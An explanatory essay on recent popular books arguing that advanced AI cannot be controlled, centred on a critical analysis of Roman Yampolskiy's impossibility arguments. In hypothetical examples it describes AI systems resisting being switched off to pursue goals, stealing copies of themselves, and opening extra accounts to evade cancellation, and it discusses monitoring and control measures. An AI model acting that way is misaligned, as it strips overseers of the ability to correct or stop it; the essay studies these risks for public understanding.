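# General-audience books of 2022–2026 arguing that advanced AI cannot be controlled

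## Which books are these, and what do they mean by "uncontrollable"?

The control problem is the question of how people can stay safely in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) that is more capable than they are. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked on it for decades, and since the early 2010s some of them, along with a few journalists, have written about it for the general public. Four of the lesser-known books are Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023), Roman Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026). All four authors doubt that people can reliably control the advanced AI that companies are trying to build, but they give different reasons and do not all mean the same thing by "uncontrollable".

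### The books and their authors

Darren McKee (2023) published *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* on November 17, 2023. He is a Canadian who has worked for more than 15 years as a policy analyst and senior policy adviser, according to his profile on Qwoted, a website that connects journalists with experts. He also sits on the board of advisors of AIGS Canada, an AI safety and governance network, and hosts *The Reality Check*, a podcast that had over 4.5 million downloads according to Clearer Thinking, an interview podcast, when he was a guest there. McKee comes from outside AI research, but people in the field have endorsed the book. MIT physicist Max Tegmark did so on the front cover, in a blurb that the podcast London Futurists quoted when McKee appeared on it. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, lists *Uncontrollable*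 first among its introductions for readers with no prior knowledge.

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the only one of the four who studies AI safety professionally. Before the 2024 book, he edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), a collection of papers by many contributors. His book is the most technical of the four.

Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, warned about advanced AI in *Our Final Invention* (2013), well before chatbots made the subject popular, and he returns to it in *The Intelligence Explosion*. The title is a technical term for a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors.

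Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who has written cover stories for *The Nation* and the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. *Obsolete* is his first book, and it came out later than he had planned. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post on an online forum, Lovely (2026) promised copies in May to readers who ordered from the publisher and a general release on June 23. Busboys and Poets' *OBSOLETE*, a Washington bookseller's announcement of an October talk by Lovely, lists a 384-page paperback dated September 29, 2026. The book's website describes it as "out now". The subtitle in the forum post included "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace You", but the website for Lovely's *Obsolete* has "Us" in place of "You".

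Lovely's position differs a little from those of the other three. According to Christopher Webb's review of the book in Jacobin, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely divides the debate into "worriers", who think human-level AI is possible and probably catastrophic; "critics", who doubt that it is possible; and "accelerationists", who want it as fast as possible. McKee, Yampolskiy and Barrat are plainly worriers, while Lovely calls himself a "reformer", meaning someone who traces both the present harms of AI and its possible catastrophes to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability.

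The four books are nonfiction works for general readers from the years 2022 to 2026, each by a safety researcher or an independent advocate who argues that people cannot reliably control advanced AI. The best-known book that fits this description is the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a related argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay he put online for free. He argues that people could not keep control of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and so should not build it.

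Other titles come close, but each fails one criterion. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, is a textbook. *The Number* (2022), about an AI that takes over the world to make a number go up, is a novel. Mo Gawdat's *Scary Smart* came out in 2021, a year too early.

### The gap McKee saw

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus, a journalist who covers AI, places *Uncontrollable* in a long line of works on catastrophic risk. The line begins with three books that most later authors take as their starting point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presents AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Center for AI Safety, in *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, credits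 Bostrom's book with launching modern concern about AI safety. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) explores possible futures with advanced AI, from utopia to extinction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the problem of making powerful AI compatible with people and leans towards the solutions his own laboratory favours.

While writing his own book, McKee set out to read every other nonfiction, nontechnical book on AI, partly to learn what else was on the market. In early 2023 he circulated a list of forty, published from 2005 to 2022, and asked for additions. He preferred books from the previous five years and did not want textbooks or books mainly for academics.

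Very few of the forty books on the list are about losing control of AI. Judging by their subjects, five deal chiefly with how people might keep powerful AI safe: the three by Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), and Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), which also portrays the community that worries about the question. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers AI as one existential risk among several. None of the sixteen books from 2021 and 2022 is mainly about the control problem. They cover computer chips, the metaverse, business forecasting, warfare, and the effect of robots on people's love lives. McKee did put Gawdat's book in a short supplementary list of possibilities, noting that it had not held his interest. The supplement also includes the volume that Yampolskiy edited in 2018.

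The books that did cover the subject were dated. AISafety.info notes that Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* before deep learning, the method behind today's AI, came to dominate the field, so the book doesn't cover large language models, the systems that power chatbots. Even the newest of the five came out two years before ChatGPT. Some were also hard for beginners. AISafety.info recommends Christian's book to readers with some interest in machine learning and warns that Bostrom's may take a lot more time. That left room for an up-to-date book on the danger of superintelligence that a complete beginner could follow, and McKee wrote one. The blurb of *Uncontrollable* overstates this by calling it "a first-of-its-kind publication", since McKee's own list includes five predecessors, but the book did fill that narrower gap.

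### Control, alignment, AGI and superintelligence

Control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Popular writing often treats them as the same thing.

Suppose a family gives an AI assistant a bank card and asks it to keep the weekly food bill under $150. Finding cheaper shops would be what the family meant, but if the assistant stops ordering the grandmother's gluten-free bread, it has stayed under the limit in a way nobody wanted, which is a failure of alignment. The family still has control as long as someone notices the missing bread, tells the assistant to order it again and can cancel the card if that doesn't work.

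So control can make up for poor alignment, at least for a while. In Kraus's larger-scale examples, cheap, fast language models could search a powerful system's outputs and emails for signs of malice, and better security at an AI company could keep the system from stealing a copy of itself. Neither measure changes the system's goals. Conversely, a family with a perfectly aligned assistant would hardly miss the power to cancel the card. But they would need to know that it was perfectly aligned, and it is hard to see how they could find out except by using it for some time while they could still correct it.

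Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. For the family, this would be an assistant that could also file the tax return, tutor the children and do both parents' office jobs. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligent assistant would understand the household's money better than any accountant the family could hire to check on it. If it had some reason to keep spending, it could open another account in case they cancelled the card. The authors spend time on whether people can always switch AI off because that is the obvious reply to worries about it. The question came up in McKee's interview on Clearer Thinking, and Lovely titled a chapter "Just Unplug It", in quotation marks.

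Lovely uses a different definition of AGI, taken from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the ordinary definition because the system has to beat people, not just match them, but looser because unpaid tasks don't count. Lovely then asks readers to picture a machine that produces labour, which he names the "Obsoleting Machine", instead of a mind. A company could in principle keep complete control of a machine that took everybody's job, and the people out of work would be no better off for it. Part of what alarms Lovely is therefore that most people would lose power to a few owners, rather than that all people would lose power to AI.

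Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about its meaning. They use "superintelligence" instead, but Kraus quotes two descriptions of it from their book that are not equivalent. The first is AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The second, AI "smarter than humanity collectively", sets a higher bar. A system could outperform any individual chemist or lawyer and still be outperformed by several thousand of them working together with good tools. How frightening superintelligence is depends a good deal on which description an author means.

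### Three claims behind one word

McKee and Yampolskiy both put "uncontrollable" in their titles but disagree about what it means. Across the four books, the word stands for at least three separate claims.

Yampolskiy claims that controlling superintelligence is impossible in principle. He appeals to impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can do a stated thing under stated assumptions. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it is impossible to divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. But that result depends on the ruler being unmarked, and the ancient Greeks knew that two marks on it make the task possible. Yampolskiy's argument depends on whether the proofs are sound and whether their assumptions fit the AI systems that people will actually build.

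McKee makes the weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. The subtitle of *Uncontrollable* refers to a "race to save the world", which implies that the race can be won, and the blurb reads "We are not prepared. Yet, we can be." On this view, control is like finding longitude at sea in 1700, a problem that had long defeated capable people and that a clockmaker later solved. Yudkowsky and Soares also make the weaker claim, despite the finality of their title. According to Kraus, they hold that the problem is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill", which leaves open whether people with more knowledge could solve it.

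Lovely sees competition as the main obstacle. Even if researchers found a way to control advanced AI, companies and governments racing one another might not take the time to use it. In *Help me launch Obsolete* he predicts that unregulated companies will do whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best. They may do some, because customers dislike assistants that ignore instructions, but the market doesn't guarantee that it will be enough. Fear of foreign rivals adds to the pressure. Lovely even calls a technical solution to alignment "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the problems he describes.

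Barrat combines the claim about missing knowledge with the claim about competition. He argues that companies are racing to release systems whose inner workings they do not understand. The two claims support each other because a race leaves less time to learn how the systems work.

Different evidence would count against each of these claims. A flaw in the proofs, or a good reason to think they don't apply to real systems, would damage Yampolskiy's case but not Lovely's. A control method that worked on very capable systems would answer McKee, but Lovely would still want to know what obliged every company to adopt it. A treaty or a strict law would partly address Lovely's worry. It wouldn't refute an impossibility proof, though it would keep people from testing one.

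They also point to different remedies. If people merely lack the knowledge to control AI, a moratorium, meaning an agreed or legally imposed halt to developing some kind of AI, could give researchers time and might end once they succeeded. If control is impossible, the halt would have to be permanent. If competition is the obstacle, more research changes little until someone restrains the competitors. Lovely concludes that the only adequate answer is to stop, even though he does not believe that control is impossible.

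More recently, Lovely (2026) has written that humanity has already lost control of AI. In *Arrêter l'IA ?*, the French version of a September article for *The Guardian*, Lovely recalls wondering whether and when this would happen, and answers that it happened practically as soon as it could. This claim is about particular events involving existing systems, none of them a superintelligence by the usual definition, and incident reports can support or undermine it. Even if Lovely is right about those events, Yampolskiy's conclusion does not follow, because people can lose control of a system through avoidable haste or carelessness.

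## How does Roman Yampolskiy argue that control is impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy takes the strongest position in these books. He holds that people cannot stay both safe and in charge once a machine is far more intelligent than they are, and that better design will not change this. He argues this most fully in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an 84-page article in a cybersecurity journal. His draft, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has almost the same abstract and predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

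Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) makes the same argument within a broader discussion of AI. The sixth of its thirteen chapters, "Uncontrollability", takes up about 70 of the book's 264 pages and keeps the article's headings in their original order. The chapters on unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability keep the headings of papers he wrote between 2016 and 2019. The publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, quotes conclusions that match the article's almost word for word. Most of what the book adds is on related subjects: accidents, legal personhood, machine consciousness, the ownership of AI and the people who doubt that AI is dangerous. One of these added chapters, more hopeful than the rest, outlines a separate simulated universe for each person, so that nobody would have to merge all human values into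 one set.

### The question and the hardest case

Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they try to solve it. Yampolskiy says that nobody had done this for the control problem. He found blog posts and forum comments on the question, but no rigorous proof in either direction. He wants to show that control is impossible in the strict sense, meaning that a mathematical proof rules it out given certain axioms. Yudkowsky once said that people also use "impossible" to mean "I can't see any way to do that", which is what he had always meant when he called safe AI impossible.

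Yampolskiy gathered more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and condensed them into one question: how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A solution has to deliver safety, control and the benefit together. If people never built the machine, they would be safe from it and in control but get no benefit, and if they built it and obeyed it, they might be safe and well looked after but would not be in control. Most of his argument is about a conflict between safety and control.

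He also demands certainty that a machine is safe. He would reject one even if it made dangerous mistakes no more often than a careful person does, because where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". People in computer security tend to think this way, and Yampolskiy directs a cybersecurity laboratory. In earlier work he proposed a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", which holds that every security system fails given enough time.

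Some AI systems are easy to control. A programmer can read the code of a fixed tic-tac-toe program and check everything it will ever do. Systems that learn are harder to control, and AGI and superintelligence are harder still. Yampolskiy analyses only what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Cryptographers also plan for the worst case, and he expects that technical progress will eventually lead to this one, perhaps with a single chance to get it right. He adds that a method able to control a self-improving superintelligence could also control any simpler system.

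A method for controlling a self-improving superintelligence would also work on weaker systems, but a proof that no such method exists would leave open whether people can control those weaker systems, perhaps including AGI. Yampolskiy accepts this and leaves the easier cases to future work.

Yampolskiy divides control methods into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for instance by isolating it from the outside world, fitting an off switch or setting trip wires that warn of misbehaviour. Motivational control means designing the machine so that it doesn't want to do harm. Like most researchers, he regards capability control as a temporary measure for superintelligence. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers have proposed designs that would accept interruption, but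 he doubts that these would still work on a superintelligence. Long-term control would therefore depend on how a machine responds to people's instructions and wishes.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit control* the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. In 2022 he thought that assistants such as Siri worked like this. Under *implicit control* the car has some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder when it is safe. Under *aligned control* the car works out from what it knows about the passenger that she probably needs a toilet, so it drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated control* the car takes her to the gym without being asked, because a workout would do her good.

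The more the car works out for itself, the less the passenger's instructions determine what it does. Yampolskiy says that by the time the car is driving to the gym, the AI is in control. Under delegated control, then, the passenger has no real control unless they can still cancel the trip. Yampolskiy includes delegated control because he thinks nearly all recent work on friendly AI aims to put machines in charge without hurting anyone.

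He briefly considers a fifth arrangement, in which person and machine merge into a cyborg. It might help at first. But the AI part would keep improving while the brain stayed the same, and he expects the slower human part to become a bottleneck and eventually drop out.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Yampolskiy says he tests each option by asking whether it is safe, whether people are in control, and whether they can undo the result if they don't like it. In the article, he formally claims that none of the four types can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty.

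### "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control, in which an AI carries out every order literally. If someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!", obeying would require it to disobey and so break the order, and disobeying would break the order too. There is therefore at least one order the AI cannot follow, so explicit control is never complete.

Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!" is modeled on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Kurt Gödel used a related self-referring sentence to show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!", which you break by obeying it, from an impossible order such as "draw a four-sided triangle", which you don't break just by trying to follow it. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter essay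 version in Daily Philosophy, presents the same paradox and reaches the same conclusion about explicit control.

The paradox proves only a narrow point. No soldier or office clerk can follow the order "Disobey!" either, and it is debatable whether that makes them uncontrolled. Yampolskiy's more practical objection to explicit control is stronger. People give careless, contradictory and sometimes murderous orders, and a machine that followed all of them would be only as safe as the worst person with access to it. For example, the car that stops on the highway exactly as its passenger ordered may get her killed.

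### Whose wishes would the machine carry out?

Under delegated control, an AI avoids bad orders by acting without waiting to be told what to do. Here Yampolskiy mainly criticizes Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligence would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. It would then act on that rather than on what they want now.

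Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the humanity at the end of this imagined development H10000000, where the large number stands for many steps of improvement. The superintelligence takes its instructions from H10000000, but the people alive are H0, and they would not accept a sudden switch to the values of H10000000. A villager in 1300 would hardly have accepted the values of a modern city overnight, and the gap here could be far wider. The superintelligence would then have to overrule the living, alter them until they agreed, or replace them. Overruling them would take away their control, and he argues that if it altered or replaced them, the people it was supposed to keep safe would no longer exist.

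The improved humanity might also want something lethal. Yampolskiy's example is antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a superintelligence notices that nobody suffers from not existing and concludes, out of benevolence, that conscious beings would be better off not existing.

He then extends the argument to any machine that acts as an ideal adviser. If its values were the same as ours, he says, it would be of little use to us, and if its values were better than ours, it would have to impose them. He concludes that as long as the values differ, people are neither safe nor in control. The first claim is weak, since a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still help by knowing more medicine.

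Yampolskiy writes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." He compares life under a benevolent superintelligence to a baby's life with its parents. Babies are much better off because more intelligent beings look after them, but they don't run the household.

Yampolskiy offers no separate paradox for implicit or aligned control. He treats them as compromises between explicit and delegated control, each giving up some control for some safety and guaranteeing neither. When the car waits for the shoulder, the passenger no longer decides exactly when it stops, but she is less likely to be hit by a truck. When it drives on to the rest stop, she gives up more control and relies on the car's guess about why she spoke. He illustrates the trade-off with curves in which autonomy rises and control falls as a system becomes more capable. At a balance point along the curves, people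 give up some capability to keep some control. He allows that a system at that point could still be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. But he doesn't derive the curves from a theorem or from measurements, so the case against implicit and aligned control is less formal than the word "proof" suggests.

Yampolskiy thinks deliberate misuse is the hardest point for his opponents to answer. An AI that resists malicious users must be able to refuse people, so everyone else loses some freedom to use it as they see fit. Without that resistance, malicious users can turn the AI against everybody.

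### Predicting, understanding and checking

In his chapters on unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability, Yampolskiy argues that three ways a manager can supervise a cleverer employee would not be reliable with a superintelligence. The manager can get a sense of what the employee is likely to do, ask for reasons when something looks odd, and have someone check the work.

The argument about prediction first appeared in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its final goal. In a short proof, he argues that if a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so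 he concludes that no person could predict all its decisions.

The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew that it would try to win but not which move it would play next. Yet they could sensibly have bet on the result, and Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes are often easier to predict than actions. We can predict what a common physical process will do without following each atom, and he agrees that people can do better than chance with intelligent systems too. He worries about how a system will reach its goal, because there are endless ways to reach any goal and he thinks most of them have bad side effects. A passenger may be quite sure that her car will get her to the airport but not know what it will hit on the way.

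Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is about asking an AI to explain its decisions. In its main example, a bank approves or refuses loans using a neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting many numerical weights. The network looks at a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation of a refusal would list all hundred facts and all the weights, which would be accurate but useless to the applicant. The bank could instead name the two facts that mattered most. The applicant would understand that, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way. Real systems can have billions of weights, which makes it much harder for an explanation to be both complete and understandable.

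He supports this with a result about data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model and still contain everything relevant to the decision, so it is a kind of lossless compression. No method can losslessly shorten every possible message. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only six shorter ones: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If every three-digit string had a shorter code, at least two would have to share one, and nobody could tell which was meant. He concludes that some decisions will have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than the model. The counting is sound, but it shows only that some strings can't be shortened. It doesn't establish how many of the decisions people care about lack a shorter, complete explanation. An AI could make only decisions it can explain briefly, but Yampolskiy says it would then sometimes pass over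 the best decision, which could itself be dangerous.

Incomprehensibility is the related problem that people may be unable to understand an AI's explanation of a decision. A chess computer can show that giving up its queen forces checkmate in twelve moves, and a patient player could follow the moves. Other justifications may be too long or complex for any human to follow. Programmers can in principle rewrite a neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, but people could read every line without understanding the whole. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to simplify its explanations for us, much as parents leave out DNA when a five-year-old asks where babies come from. This creates practical problems, because engineers can't repair a failure they don't understand, and people who get used to accepting answers without explanations won't notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative.

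In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy starts from mathematical proofs, which other mathematicians or computer programs check for errors. These checkers can also make mistakes, so someone should check them too, and so on without end. Suppose each checker independently misses a given error one time in ten. The chance that the error goes undetected is 10% after one check, 1% after two and 0.1% after three, and it never reaches zero however many checks are added. The last checker in the chain is usually a human being, whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect.

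Software has the same problem, since a program that checks other programs may itself have bugs. AI makes the problem worse because a learning system can behave in new ways in situations its designers never foresaw. Yampolskiy suggests that capability and control are related like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where more precision about one means less about the other. The comparison is loose, because he offers no equivalent of the exact inequality that physicists have for position and momentum.

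Yampolskiy also concedes that repeated checking should give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". Unverifiability therefore rules out certainty but allows very high confidence. He ends the paper by noting that its own argument is also unverifiable, so it is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

### Impossibility results from other fields

A problem is unsolvable if solving it would require solving a smaller problem that is provably unsolvable. Yampolskiy uses this principle to bring in results from thirteen fields. He presents them mostly as long quotations and admits that this forces him to cherry-pick.

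Some of the results Yampolskiy borrows from other fields bear directly on control. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. A man who loses at chess may be a weak player who wanted to win or a strong player who wanted to lose, and his moves are the same either way. An AI that learned human wishes only by watching people would need extra assumptions to tell such cases apart. Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, which matters to anyone who wants a machine to serve everybody at once. Other results are less closely related to control, such as a warning, cited in Yampolskiy's section on astronomy, that nobody could decontaminate a message from hostile aliens with certainty.

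The result that most closely fits Yampolskiy's argument is the law of requisite variety, formulated by W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things). The law concerns how many different situations a regulator can deal with. According to Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it.

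Ashby explained the law as a game, and the online post *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces part of his account. A player called D chooses a disturbance. The regulator, R, sees the choice and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each combination. R wins if it gets the outcome it wants. The standard setting also assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same outcome.

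A clock with only an hour hand is a simple example. R wants the hand to point to 12. D can leave it there or move it to any other hour, so there are 12 possible disturbances. R has 4 responses: leave the hand alone, or turn it back one, two or three hours.

- If the hand is at 12, 1, 2 or 3, R can bring it to 12.
- If it is at 4, 5, 6 or 7, R can't reach 12 but can always bring it to 4.
- If it is at 8, 9, 10 or 11, R can always bring it to 8.

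R has cut twelve possible positions down to three, and no strategy could do better. Turning the hand back two hours, for example, brings it to 4 from only one starting position, 6. Each of the four responses reaches a given final position from only one start, so at most four starting positions can end up in the same place. Twelve disturbances therefore produce at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. R would need all twelve responses to return the hand to 12 every time. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law with a theorem by Claude Shannon about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

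Yampolskiy applies the law by treating people as the regulator and the superintelligence as the source of disturbances. Human overseers might be able to approve a plan, amend it, reject it or shut the machine down, while the machine could come up with far more than twelve plans. He also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't build an accurate model of something much more intelligent than themselves, so they can't regulate it. The clock calculation, however, depends on the condition about repeated responses. A reliable off switch would violate that condition because it leads to the same outcome whatever the machine was doing.

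Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby on regulators that respond to errors. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. If it always kept the room at exactly the right temperature, it would have no error to respond to, so a regulator of this kind can never be perfect. Companies that fix an AI system after each failure similarly need failures to learn what to fix, which is tolerable when the failures are small.

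### Can a program check whether another program is harmful?

A more direct result comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Yampolskiy quotes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that builds on Turing's result.

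No safety checker can correctly report, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T stops on a given input. We would write a new program that first runs T on that input harmlessly in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. A related result, Rice's theorem, extends the point from harm to every non-trivial feature of a program's behaviour.

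The result depends on the words "every program," much as the proof about dividing angles depends on the ruler being unmarked. Programmers can write a particular program so that it is easy to check, as the tic-tac-toe example shows. Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. He also quotes the standard reply from Stuart Russell, who says that our chances of controlling a superintelligent black box from outer space would be roughly zero, but that engineers get to design the machines they will have to control.

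Yampolskiy agrees with Russell in theory but disagrees about practice, because so few researchers work on safety. A leading machine learning conference may draw 10,000 people, while its safety workshop draws at most about 100, or 1%. If each safety researcher were ten times as productive as everyone else, their share of the work would be 1,000 out of 10,900, or about 9%. That leaves a chance of roughly 91% that the first AGI will come from people who did not design it for safety from the start, in which case, he says, we will be dealing with an arbitrary program after all.

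This rough calculation treats every researcher as equally likely to build the first AGI, although a few companies with enormous computers are much more likely to do so than everyone else. The claim that most developers will neglect safety is also a forecast rather than a theorem, and it could turn out wrong if they changed their priorities. It has more in common with Lovely's complaint about competition than with Turing's proof.

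### How certain is he?

By the end of the article, Yampolskiy says categorically that people cannot permanently control a superintelligence. He rules out a safe design altogether, rather than warning that people might overlook one: "no such design is possible". He argues that any controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, and people would then have to control the controller. He predicts that every future safety mechanism will fall short and eventually fail in some way. Near the start of the article, he is more cautious and says that nobody yet knows the status of the control problem with any confidence.

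In work published in May 2022, Yampolskiy wrote that humanity faces "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". The event is the arrival of misaligned AI, which he calls the only possible outcome without an effective safety programme. He is nearly certain of misalignment, but says only that it could lead to catastrophe. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the announcement for his 2024 book, repeats the sentence and also calls the development of superintelligence almost guaranteed.

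The article gives no percentage for the chance of catastrophe, but it quotes other people's odds on solving alignment. Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of vast future suffering, put the chance of success at about 80% after allowing for the views of more pessimistic people. By success he meant only that AI systems would follow their operators' goals. Another writer gave humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within twenty years. Yampolskiy treats optimistic figures like Baumann's as personal opinion and says the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks control is possible.

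### What he recommends

Yampolskiy wants that proof before anyone builds the machine. The announcement says, more bluntly than the article, that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. The article adds that the proof would ideally be constructive, showing how to build the control mechanism and not merely that one exists. If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence cannot be controlled, nobody will ever produce such a proof for it, so his demand amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

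Work on other kinds of AI could continue. Yampolskiy wants developers to separate controllable systems clearly from uncontrollable ones. He suggests exploring collections of powerful but narrow systems, which together might do much of what an AGI could do. Each would be easier to control than a single general system. This approach would trade some general ability for safety, and it would leave people with at least one important job, as general thinkers.

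He also wants people to be able to reverse their decisions. According to the announcement, people should be able to modify, limit and undo AI, and it should explain itself in ordinary language. In the article he objects to Yudkowsky's view that the programmers must eventually make a final decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. But the ability to undo an AI is a form of control, and by Yampolskiy's own argument people could not count on it against a superintelligence, so it is useful mainly for less capable systems. He also warns that safety features can create new weaknesses. Intruders could use a mechanism that lets operators correct an AI as a back door.

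Yampolskiy says that people should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI. He also asks for more money and effort for safety research, because he says AI can become safer in proportion to the work people put in. His wording is milder than the summary in Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, which described his message as a call for researchers, companies and governments to stop developing AI. A limited moratorium makes most sense for the systems he left out of the proof, since researchers could use the time to find out which of them people can control.

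## Does Yampolskiy's argument prove as much as it claims?

Yampolskiy concludes more than he tries to prove. He introduces the proof by promising to show that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", but by the end of the article he calls superintelligence "uncontrollable to begin with". People have partial control over most of the things they rely on. For example, they don't call air travel uncontrollable just because an airline can't guarantee that a plane will land safely.

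Other writers on impossibility also define control strictly. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, concludes that complete control of AGI and superintelligence is unattainable, and defines complete control as "full predictability of AI actions and total adherence to safety requirements". Even a skilled rider lacks complete control of a horse by that definition, because horses are never fully predictable. A sceptic could accept both Yampolskiy's and Haider's conclusions about complete control and still expect people to manage advanced AI about as well as they manage aircraft.

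### Why he wants certainty

Yampolskiy says that partial safety is worthless when all of humanity is at stake, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. After an air crash, by contrast, investigators work out what went wrong and the next plane is safer.

In a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compared a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into numbered premises. One is that permanently guaranteeing the safety of AI would require writing the most complex program ever without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

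Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, but nobody has found a comparable law about safety. Safety also doesn't require software to have zero bugs. A navigation app that misspells a street name has a bug but can still give correct directions. Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence might search for flaws and exploit ones that would be harmless in other software. As he says about security, defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. That is a good reason to expect serious failures, but it doesn't make a fatal one certain.

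### How small risks add up

Yampolskiy's reply is stronger when the risk lasts for a long time. If there is a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 years it is below 1%. A smaller risk only postpones the problem. At one in a million per year, the chance of survival would fall to a half after roughly 700,000 years.

All this assumes that the risk stays the same. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to no more than 2%, however many years pass, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

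| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every year | 98% | 98% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year | 90% | 90% |
| 1% in year one, 1/2% in year two, 1/3% in year three, and so on | 95% | 0% |

In the last row, the risk keeps falling, but too slowly for permanent safety, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87%. Ruling out permanent safety therefore doesn't rule out safety for any period that people plan for.

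So a lack of certainty leads to near-certain disaster only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Yampolskiy has reasons to think it won't. He says every safety patch introduces new weaknesses, and that researchers find just as many problems however closely they look. A self-improving machine would also become more capable each year while its human overseers stayed much the same, so the risk might even rise.

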